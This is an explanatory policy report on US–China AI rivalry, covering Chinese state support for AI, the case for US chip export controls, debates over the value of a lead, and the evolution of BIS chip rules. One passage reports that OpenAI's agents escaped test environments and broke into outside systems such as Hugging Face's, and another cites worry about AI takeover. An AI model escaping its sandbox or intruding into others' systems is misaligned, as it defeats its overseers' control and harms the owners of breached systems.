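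American companies often have to wait for power. Tian and Wen report that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for important grid parts have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some from China. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens the American lead. Elon Musk has predicted that China will eventually have far more computing power than any other country, partly because of its electricity supply.

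Musk's prediction depends on China getting enough chips. Cheap power can partly offset the inefficiency of Chinese chips, because a data centre can run more of them to do the same work. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres, but only if they used Chinese chips. But more electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips, and the planned spending of $650 billion suggests that grid delays have not yet stopped American companies from expanding. Electricity will become a bigger advantage for China if its chip supply improves or if US grid delays get worse.

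### Orders to buy Chinese chips

Chinese authorities have increasingly told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported a broader instruction for data centres with any state funding. New centres had to use only Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

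Such orders give Chinese chipmakers customers they might not win on quality. The chipmakers get revenue to invest, and engineers at the large companies using their chips find and report faults. State-owned telecoms companies have placed large orders for Huawei's chips, according to Caixin's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China’s Five-Year Plan* (2025). ByteDance ordered 200,000 chips from Cambricon, which later reported its first profit.

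The buyers bear the cost, since they may have to use slower chips and rewrite software they built for Nvidia's. DiPippo and colleagues see this as part of a wider change. Tax revenue is weak, and direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases have levelled off or fallen since about 2022. The government has turned instead to instructions that make companies pay for its industrial goals. That keeps the expense out of the public budget but makes it very hard to measure.

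Chinese companies sold nearly 41% of the AI chips bought in China in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan cites. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90% of the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share had dropped from 95% to zero. Both accounts can be roughly right, since IDC covered the whole year and Huang was describing that autumn. But neither separates the effect of Beijing's orders from that of the US government's restrictions on Nvidia's sales at the same time.

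### Why private companies build the models

Private companies still develop most of China's leading models. DiPippo and colleagues describe a deliberate division of labour in which the government wants state-owned companies to run security-sensitive industries and those that need huge investments in basic supplies, and leaves fast-moving fields such as AI and electric vehicles mostly to private firms. Officials can still influence those firms. State bodies own "golden shares" of 1% to 2% in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. These stakes are worth little financially but can come with board seats and veto powers.

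State-backed laboratories have a supporting role. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, does basic research, trains specialists and helps set industry standards.

Competition among the private companies is intense. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. Two years later DeepSeek made its 75% price cut on the V4-Pro model permanent. Companies also offer millions to hire researchers away from rivals.

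Local governments add to the rivalry. Lin writes that more than 30 provincial-level governments are backing their preferred AI companies, sometimes against the central government's priorities. Anhui province's AI plan cites competition with other regions as a reason to invest. A developer that loses one sponsor can therefore find another, and weak companies can survive longer than they would on their own income.

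Low prices help spread AI through the economy, as the government wants, but they leave developers with less money for chips and experiments. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies closed or deregistered in two years. Many Chinese financiers see this as a sign of a bubble, but ChinaTalk thinks it is more likely the result of industrial policy. On this view, the government encourages far more companies than the market can support and accepts that most will fail. This can produce a few very strong companies, but money is lost on the others.

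### Research on whether the tools work

Some of the strongest evidence that the state can help AI companies comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines what happened when companies won contracts from Chinese police forces. A company that analyses street-camera video for the police gets a great many images of faces. It may be able to reuse an algorithm trained on them in a commercial product, such as a system that tracks shoppers. But the contract also takes up engineers' time, so the company could instead develop fewer commercial products.

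The economists identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and matched them to a database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each company's new software in official registration records and used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. They then compared how much software output changed after each kind of contract:

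effect of extra data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-scarce contract

Every company in this comparison had won a police contract, so general benefits such as income and prestige should be largely the same for both groups. Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than those with data-scarce contracts. They also produced more government software, so the police work had not simply displaced commercial work. The two groups had been developing software at similar rates before the contracts. Better access to capital or political connections did not explain the result.

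The design is careful, but it measures the number of products better than their value. The neural network matched human judgements about the intended customer only 72% of the time. The finding may not apply to language models, which learn mostly from text, so police video is of little use in training them. The study still shows that the state can help AI companies by giving them data they can't get elsewhere.

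The evidence on government venture capital is weaker. In a study of guidance funds, Beraja, Peng and colleagues found that government funds chose AI companies that had produced less software than those chosen by private funds. Those companies then increased their output faster than the privately backed ones. Government funds were also relatively more active in poorer regions, which private investors tend to neglect.

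Private investors often followed the government into AI companies. Among companies with both kinds of funding, 71% received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. Private money was more likely to follow when a government fund chose the company directly than when the government money came through another fund. This suggests that investors valued the government's choice as a sign of future support, as well as the money itself.

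The study does not prove that government money caused the growth. A company with two products can double its output more easily than one with twenty, and officials may have picked companies that were about to grow anyway. Stanford SCCEI also says it is unclear whether the extra innovation justifies the expense.

Research on other industries gives more reason for caution. *Wins and Losses*, a CSIS survey of studies of Chinese industrial policy, includes work by Branstetter and Li on Made in China 2025, a manufacturing programme launched in 2015. They found that companies in the programme spent a larger share of their resources on research, but that the subsidies did not increase patents or productivity between 2015 and 2018. Three years may be too short to see the full effect, especially in chips, but higher research spending alone does not show that a subsidy has worked.

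*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a broad RAND policy assessment and not a statistical test, concludes that private companies drive most of China's progress in AI, but that the state makes them more competitive by supporting research, training, computing power and practical uses. It also found waste, especially in how the state distributes AI chips to companies. It expected China to remain "at least a close second place" to the United States, but held back by chip controls that even very large subsidies could not easily overcome.

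### The 2017 output targets

China may have beaten the State Council's 2025 target for the size of its AI industry a year early. Caixin reports that the industry passed 900 billion yuan in 2024. If that figure refers to the core industry, it is more than double the 2025 target of 400 billion yuan and close to the 2030 target of 1 trillion.

The industry probably also met the 2020 target of 150 billion on the same measure, since otherwise it would have had to grow by more than 56% a year to reach 900 billion in 2024.

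The result depends heavily on what counts as "core", which the plan doesn't define. Caixin's figure is for "the AI industry", which matches neither of the plan's categories. If that figure includes related industries, it is less than a fifth of the 5 trillion yuan target for 2025. Officials could also move a company from one category to the other by deciding, for example, that a maker of smart cameras is an AI company.

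The number of AI companies in China depends heavily on how the label is defined. Official data counted about 5,300 in September 2025, while the registration records used in the venture capital study produced 1.4 million. Any reasonable measure of the industry's output would differ between the two groups.

Even a strict definition would not show that the plan caused the growth, because AI companies expanded quickly in many countries after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A better test would compare Chinese companies that received state support with similar ones that did not, as the facial recognition study did for data. No comparable study has yet shown how much state support contributed to China's leading language models.

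## Why does Washington want to slow China's AI, and why through chips?

American officials say they want to slow China's AI mainly because they fear it will strengthen China's military, let China overtake the United States economically and technologically, and help authoritarian governments control people. They restrict chips because Chinese developers need huge numbers of advanced ones and China cannot yet make enough. How much the United States would benefit from leading in AI is much less clear.

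Both parties support the general aim. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race argument, quotes both.

### Three fears

The official reason for the controls is military. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised them in October 2023, it wrote that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Such models could improve the design and use of advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems.

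In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith (2026) said he expects countries that master "personalized warfare" to have enormous advantages. His examples were Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders in a single night in 2025 and the drones that Ukraine launched from deep inside Russia. Feith is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and wants stricter controls.

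The economic fear is that the country that leads in AI will also lead in other fields. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, argues that AI will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and new materials, so a lead in AI would bring a lead in those fields too. Feith argues that Chinese firms with American chips could build better models and cloud services and sell them to other countries in competition with American ones. BIS did not list economic rivalry among its reasons for the controls, but it did cite a 2018 law that treats technological leadership as part of national security, which makes the economic and security motives hard to separate.

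The third fear concerns political freedom. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove that need. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Feith adds that Beijing could export such systems. But Chinese police were buying facial recognition in large quantities years before the chip controls began, so the controls can at most limit what the state does next with more capable models.

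### What China's military is buying

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes some of its contracts and requests for bids. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The total is tiny beside a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year, but the notices leave out all classified work. The PLA published 1,249 of the notices from May to December 2024, about 20% more than the 1,039 it published in the same months of 2023.

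An earlier CSET study found 343 AI equipment contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. That count cannot be compared with the later study's total to measure how fast the PLA's buying has grown, because the later study covers twice as long a period and a wider range of goods and services.

In the newer data, state-owned companies and defence research institutes took 11 of the top 15 places among suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were founded after 2010. Civilian universities also compete for contracts. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs", which would direct weapons at sea and adjust as a battle changed. Six days later, the military announced that the university had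 won a contract to build one, according to *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025).

McFaul and colleagues point out that very few of these newer suppliers are under US sanctions. A blacklist of known military companies would therefore miss many important suppliers, which is an argument for restricting chip sales to China as a whole.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for bids from the same two years. Many target areas where the US military is stronger. The PLA wants AI that can pick out submarines in sonar recordings and work out the orbits of satellites. It also wants software to help commanders make decisions, partly because it doubts the judgement of its own officers. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Another was for a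 deepfake system using video, audio and text in at least ten languages, and a third was for a tool to screen the social media activity of thousands of people.

These are mostly small projects with deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues think many are prototypes, and they could not tell which ones worked or went into service. The documents are therefore much better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it can do.

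Some of the requests were for Nvidia and AMD chips, and others were for DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek trained on American hardware. Probasco and colleagues conclude that looser controls would help the PLA. They are probably right, though the effect may be modest for many of these projects, because recognising a ship or a face takes far less compute than training a frontier model, and the government can give the military priority if chips are scarce. The controls are more likely to affect the PLA through the civilian developers whose language models it wants to use.

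### From a fixed lead to the largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip controls, Jake Sullivan (2022) announced a change in US policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead". It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

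Suppose, for example, that each new generation of chips is twice as fast as the last. Under the sliding scale, China can buy chips two generations old, which are always a quarter as fast as the newest. If the US instead freezes the limit at today's level, the chips China can buy are a quarter as fast as the newest now, an eighth as fast after one more generation and a sixteenth as fast after two, so the gap keeps growing even if Washington never tightens the rule.

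Sullivan also said export controls could be used in a new way, to harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time as well as to deny it a technology. He pointed to Russia, which the US and its allies had cut off from advanced technology after it invaded Ukraine. He said Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

US officials were already preparing the controls on chip sales to China when Beijing held large military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022. A former official told The Wire China, a business magazine, that the controls were not a response to the exercises, but that the exercises "clarified" the need to act quickly.

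In *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (2024), a study for a Berlin think tank, Klumpp and Hensing call Sullivan's aim an explicit break with earlier policy and read it as covering biotechnology and clean energy as well as computing. Sullivan named those three fields as the most important, but the only examples he gave for the new rule were chips. Klumpp and Hensing advise Washington to leave room for easing some restrictions if Beijing makes a credible and lasting change in its policies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* proposes putting more effort into America's own strengths and combining competition with cooperation on standards and AI governance. Both proposals address the problem that seeking the "largest possible" lead has no stopping point and so gives Beijing little to gain by compromising.

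Sullivan spoke two months before ChatGPT came out, and AI was only one of the computing technologies he listed. Concern about AGI became more important later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which criticizes the race argument, traces the controls partly to officials who had worried about advanced AI for years. It reports that after ChatGPT, more of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) agrees that this belief tipped Biden's policy towards holding China back.

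### Selling chips and withholding them

The Trump administration still wants to beat China, but its officials disagree about how. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised to deny advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. That month it also allowed Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, which it had blocked in April. In December it approved the stronger H200 but still barred Nvidia's newest chips.

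Supporters of the sales define winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a stronger reason to build its own. Nvidia, which wants the sales, agrees. But Sacks also said that "the leading American semiconductor should not go to China", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether to sell China the second-best chips.

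Much of this dispute is about how soon AGI will arrive. If it is a few years away, every good chip sold now could help China at the worst moment, but if it is distant, the revenue and customers matter more. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Washington has also hesitated to escalate because American industry depends on critical minerals from China, according to JPMorganChase.

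### The case for chips in four premises

Feith says talent, capital, energy, data and compute will decide the competition, and he accepts that China is strong in many of them. Washington has little control over most of these. It cannot cut off China's electricity, and research ideas spread through papers and people. Chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, so they are much easier to restrict.

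The argument for restricting them has four premises:

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI needs vast compute | Measurements of how models improve with scale, and what developers spend | Better methods can replace some of the compute |
| The US and its allies control the supply | Market shares and supply-chain records | Smuggling, rented chips abroad and reluctant allies |
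| China cannot replace the supply soon | Factory output, defect rates and company roadmaps | China may improve faster than forecasters expect |
| A lead of months or years is worth having | Forecasts of what AI will do, and reasoning about strategy | No country has yet had a large lead in very powerful AI |

People can check the first two premises because they are largely about the present, but the third needs a forecast. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. He also thinks China would have almost every other advantage if it ever solved its chip problem, so on his view the controls delay China but don't determine which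 country will lead in the end.

None of the first three premises has to hold completely. Controls that leak can still make China's progress slower and more expensive. But the more they leak, the shorter the American lead, and the more the case for controls depends on a short lead being valuable.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed recent case for a lead over China in AI. It expects that by 2028 AI will be able to transform the economy and the balance of power, and describes two possible scenarios.

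In the first scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, and prevents Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match a major American advance released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The United States and its allies use the time to secure their computer networks, sell AI around the world and set the rules for its use.

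In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Its military hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure, and developing countries buy cheap AI services from Huawei and Alibaba. Anthropic's introduction mentions China "even overtaking America", but in the full scenario China gains an advantage while its models are still slightly worse.

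Anthropic has a commercial interest in its proposals. It sells access to its models in competition with cheaper Chinese ones, and the proposals would weaken those rivals or help American companies sell abroad. It doesn't sell chips, so tighter controls would cost it little. Nvidia, whose interest is the opposite, reaches the opposite conclusion. These interests don't make either company wrong, but both need better evidence than their own forecasts.

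The scenarios illustrate Anthropic's view rather than test it, because each one pairs a policy with the result Anthropic expects from it. None covers a case in which the US tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, or the US wins a long lead and then loses control of its own AI.

### Whether a lead grows

Anthropic argues that a lead in AI will grow by itself, which would make it much more valuable. More chips already let developers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. As AI models do more of the research, the developer with the best models and the most chips can also do the most and best research. A modest advantage in hardware could then become a lasting lead in AI.

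Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, puts rough numbers on this. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. With equally capable models, it might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because research is hard to split into parts that run side by side. His two figures fit a square-root rule:

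research speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio)

At 1.9 times its rival's speed, the American lab would make as much progress in a year as the rival would in about 23 months, so its lead would grow by nearly 11 months.

That calculation assumes the Chinese lab learns nothing from the American one. But Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models and research secrets overnight, and he doubts that American labs are on course to protect themselves against a foreign government.

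The record so far gives the compounding argument limited support. Freedom Frequency estimates that America leads by six to nine months and has about seven times China's compute. If compute advantages compounded, one of that size would soon produce a much larger gap unless China could copy American work. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation for keeping the gap small. That may be right, but then a growing lead depends on stopping all three, which is much harder than having more chips. The argument will become stronger if AI takes over most of AI research, because compute would then run the researchers as well as their experiments.

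### What a few months can buy

Cybersecurity is the best example of how a short lead can be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws. Even a few months' lead matters here if defenders use the time.

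It is harder to see how a lead of a few months would produce general military superiority. In *The Race to What?*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the US is supposed to lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies still matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the US will still control it.

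Armed forces also have to adopt a model before it does them any good. Anthropic expects a government to field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", but Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best AI companies does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA does. A six-month lead could easily disappear if the leading side took a year longer to put its models into service.

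Some advocates avoid these difficulties by assuming that the leader in AI would gain much more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. That year, a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes both positions and questions whether the winner of such a race could dominate the world.

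If one new system could overpower every rival, a lead of a few months might be enough. But the other side would then have strong reasons to steal the system or attack the project before it was finished. JPMorganChase cites a RAND proposal for a "rideout" strategy that would prepare the US for such an attack and for a rival getting AGI first. If the strategy worked, the US would have less need to be first.

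### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2025 that the race for decisive dominance is a "dangerous fiction". A Transformer article based on a paper he co-wrote describes the danger as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which American leaders announce a race and try to hold China back, and Chinese leaders who had been more interested in using AI in factories and hospitals conclude that they must race too. Each government then has less patience for safety rules and less trust in any agreement.

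Critics first argue that China isn't behaving like a country in a race to AGI. Its published plans are mainly about using AI, and Transformer notes that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute for one large project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Washington's own policy has also been inconsistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a government determined to win would be unlikely to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. It warns that China may still feel forced to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

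Their second point is that AI companies and investors benefit from warnings about China. In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill on AI safety testing, warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

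The evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy is weaker. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, and Beijing was trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the controls.

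This objection weakens some arguments for controls more than others. If China is not trying to build AGI first, it makes little sense to justify the controls as a way to win that race. But the PLA's interest in using AI to find submarines does not depend on views about AGI, and neither does the use of AI for surveillance. Someone could reject the idea that China is racing to AGI and still want to keep the best chips from its military, a narrower aim that would not require the largest possible lead.

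### Using the lead to slow down

By late 2026, some people wanted an American lead for a different purpose, so that the United States could safely slow down. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below top speed, for example by limiting the compute labs use for it, while people keep using existing AI. He asks whether the United States could do this without falling behind China.

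He thinks it could, because its real advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, not its models' lead of a few months. Pacing might also delay labs less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and more careful work might avoid some of those setbacks. Labs could use the extra time to protect their models from theft. If China began to catch up, they could speed up again.

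The spare compute would not sit idle. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of them in its economy and armed forces. Parrack thinks the ratio could reach about 17. To see why, set China's total compute at 1 and America's at 9. If China spends half of its compute on research and the United States spends the same amount, the ratio of what remains is

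(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

This calculation counts American research spending only once. If four competing American labs each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would fall to 14, which is still very large.

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. A single lab with a fifth of America's compute would have only 1.8 times China's pooled compute, and by the square-root rule it would do research only about a third faster. China has shown little sign of pooling, but the government could decide to do it fairly quickly.

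Another is that the export controls might fail while the US is going slowly. This is the most serious of the three, because the controls are part of the reason for the ninefold advantage. Parrack's case for caution depends on the US having more chips, so it is also a case for strict controls on who else gets them.

The third is that the US might lose its lead by accident. American models are only months ahead, and estimates of the lead differ by months, so a government could think it was comfortably ahead when it was not. Independent checks on how much compute each lab uses for research would make it easier to speed up in time, but they would not reveal what Chinese labs were doing.

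Even a successful slowdown might not last long enough. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors verify the figures, and move much of that compute from improving models to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this is probably too short a delay to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up stronger, longer-lasting limits.

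## What do the US chip controls forbid, and how have they changed?

The US controls require exporters to get a licence from BIS to sell AI chips to China, rather than banning sales outright. BIS has rewritten the rules almost every year since October 2022, usually because companies had found a legal way round the previous version. The Trump administration has loosened the controls for some chips and, in November 2026, extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

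### How a control works

BIS publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code (3A090 for AI chips) and a technical description. An exporter whose product fits the description must apply for a licence before sending it to certain countries. BIS judges the application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application without presuming it will refuse. BIS can therefore open or close a trade by changing only the review policy.

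Some licence requirements depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that US officials consider a threat, and exporters need a licence to send them US goods, often even ordinary ones. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. Other requirements depend on what the buyer will do with the product. For example, an exporter may need a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if it knows that the item will go into a Chinese supercomputer, or is aware that this is highly likely.

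Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would miss many sales. BIS covers these sales through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a plant with essential American equipment. Nearly every advanced foundry has such equipment. In 2020 BIS used a version of this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

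Congress set out these powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS skip the usual steps of proposing a rule and taking public comments, so a new control can take effect the day BIS publishes it. An administration can loosen a control just as quickly.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

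The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, at its 8-bit peak. Its 16-bit peak gives almost the same score (989 × 16). Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. If a chip's formats give different scores, BIS uses the highest. A score of 4,800 or more puts a data centre chip in the most tightly controlled category.

### The 2022 rule and the chips designed around it

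On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the tools to make them, and computers containing them. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips.

A chip needed a licence only if it both reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the connection speed because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. Nvidia responded by making the H800 for China, which could calculate as fast as an H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

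In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, bringing the H800 under control. It also added a test of "performance density", which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without that test, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored below the limit. A very dense chip now needs a licence at a TPP of only 1,600.

*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade law firm's summary, describes the package as closing loopholes in the 2022 rules. Some were geographical, so BIS extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. From 17 November 2023, the requirement also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company operated, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rule by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

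Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for a category of less powerful chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran, 2026), describes the H20 as the upper limit of what Chinese companies could legally buy before the H200.

### Memory, tools and foundries

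By 2024 the controls covered finished AI chips, but Chinese designers could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their own processors. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those sales in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). It required a licence to send HBM to China and used the foreign direct product rule to apply that requirement to memory from South Korea.

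The same rule restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, and BIS added 140 names to the Entity List. BIS also extended US control to some chipmaking tools that foreign companies made abroad and sold to certain Chinese factories. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own export controls. The exemption avoided a dispute with two allies but left part of the tool trade under foreign rules that may differ from US rules.

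The controls also had a gap at the foundries. In October 2024 analysts found a processor die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend product, although the 2020 rule should have kept TSMC from supplying Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries can no longer rely on a customer's assurance that a chip is for something harmless. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved its designer.

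### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the movement of AI chips worldwide, because companies in other countries could buy chips and pass them on to China. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by BIS, required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for favoured ones. It also introduced the first controls on model weights (a model's trained parameters), covering some advanced models that developers had not released.

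Close partners such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom could get chips fairly freely, but buyers had to make commitments about where the chips would go. For shipments above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the buyer's certificate in advance, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. Most other countries faced national limits, and China faced a presumption of denial.

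Companies and allied governments objected to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and would replace it later. The same day, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself break US export law, as reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS gave this warning because it believed Huawei had probably obtained the chips through a violation.

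No replacement came for 18 months, and the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations during that time. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The decision had little practical effect, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. BIS did not formally withdraw the Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

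### The H20 reversals

The H20 fell below every published threshold, but TPP measures arithmetic, not memory, which was the H20's main strength. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in writing, without publishing a new threshold, that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Officials cited the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer.

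In July the administration promised to grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. So within about four months the same chip went from needing no licence, to being effectively banned, to being a source of government income. Much therefore depends on decisions that never appear in a published rule.

### The Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List could often keep buying through a subsidiary that was not listed. To stop this, BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025, which automatically applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. BIS adds the stakes together, so two listed companies with 25% each are enough, and it also counts stakes held through intermediate companies.

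The rule was in force for less than six weeks before BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Under the Federal Register (2025) notice, it was to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

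The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because exporters already need a licence to send the best chips to any company with a Chinese parent, whether or not that company is on the Entity List. For less sensitive equipment and parts, exporters may need a licence only if the buyer is on the list.

### H200 sales from January 2026

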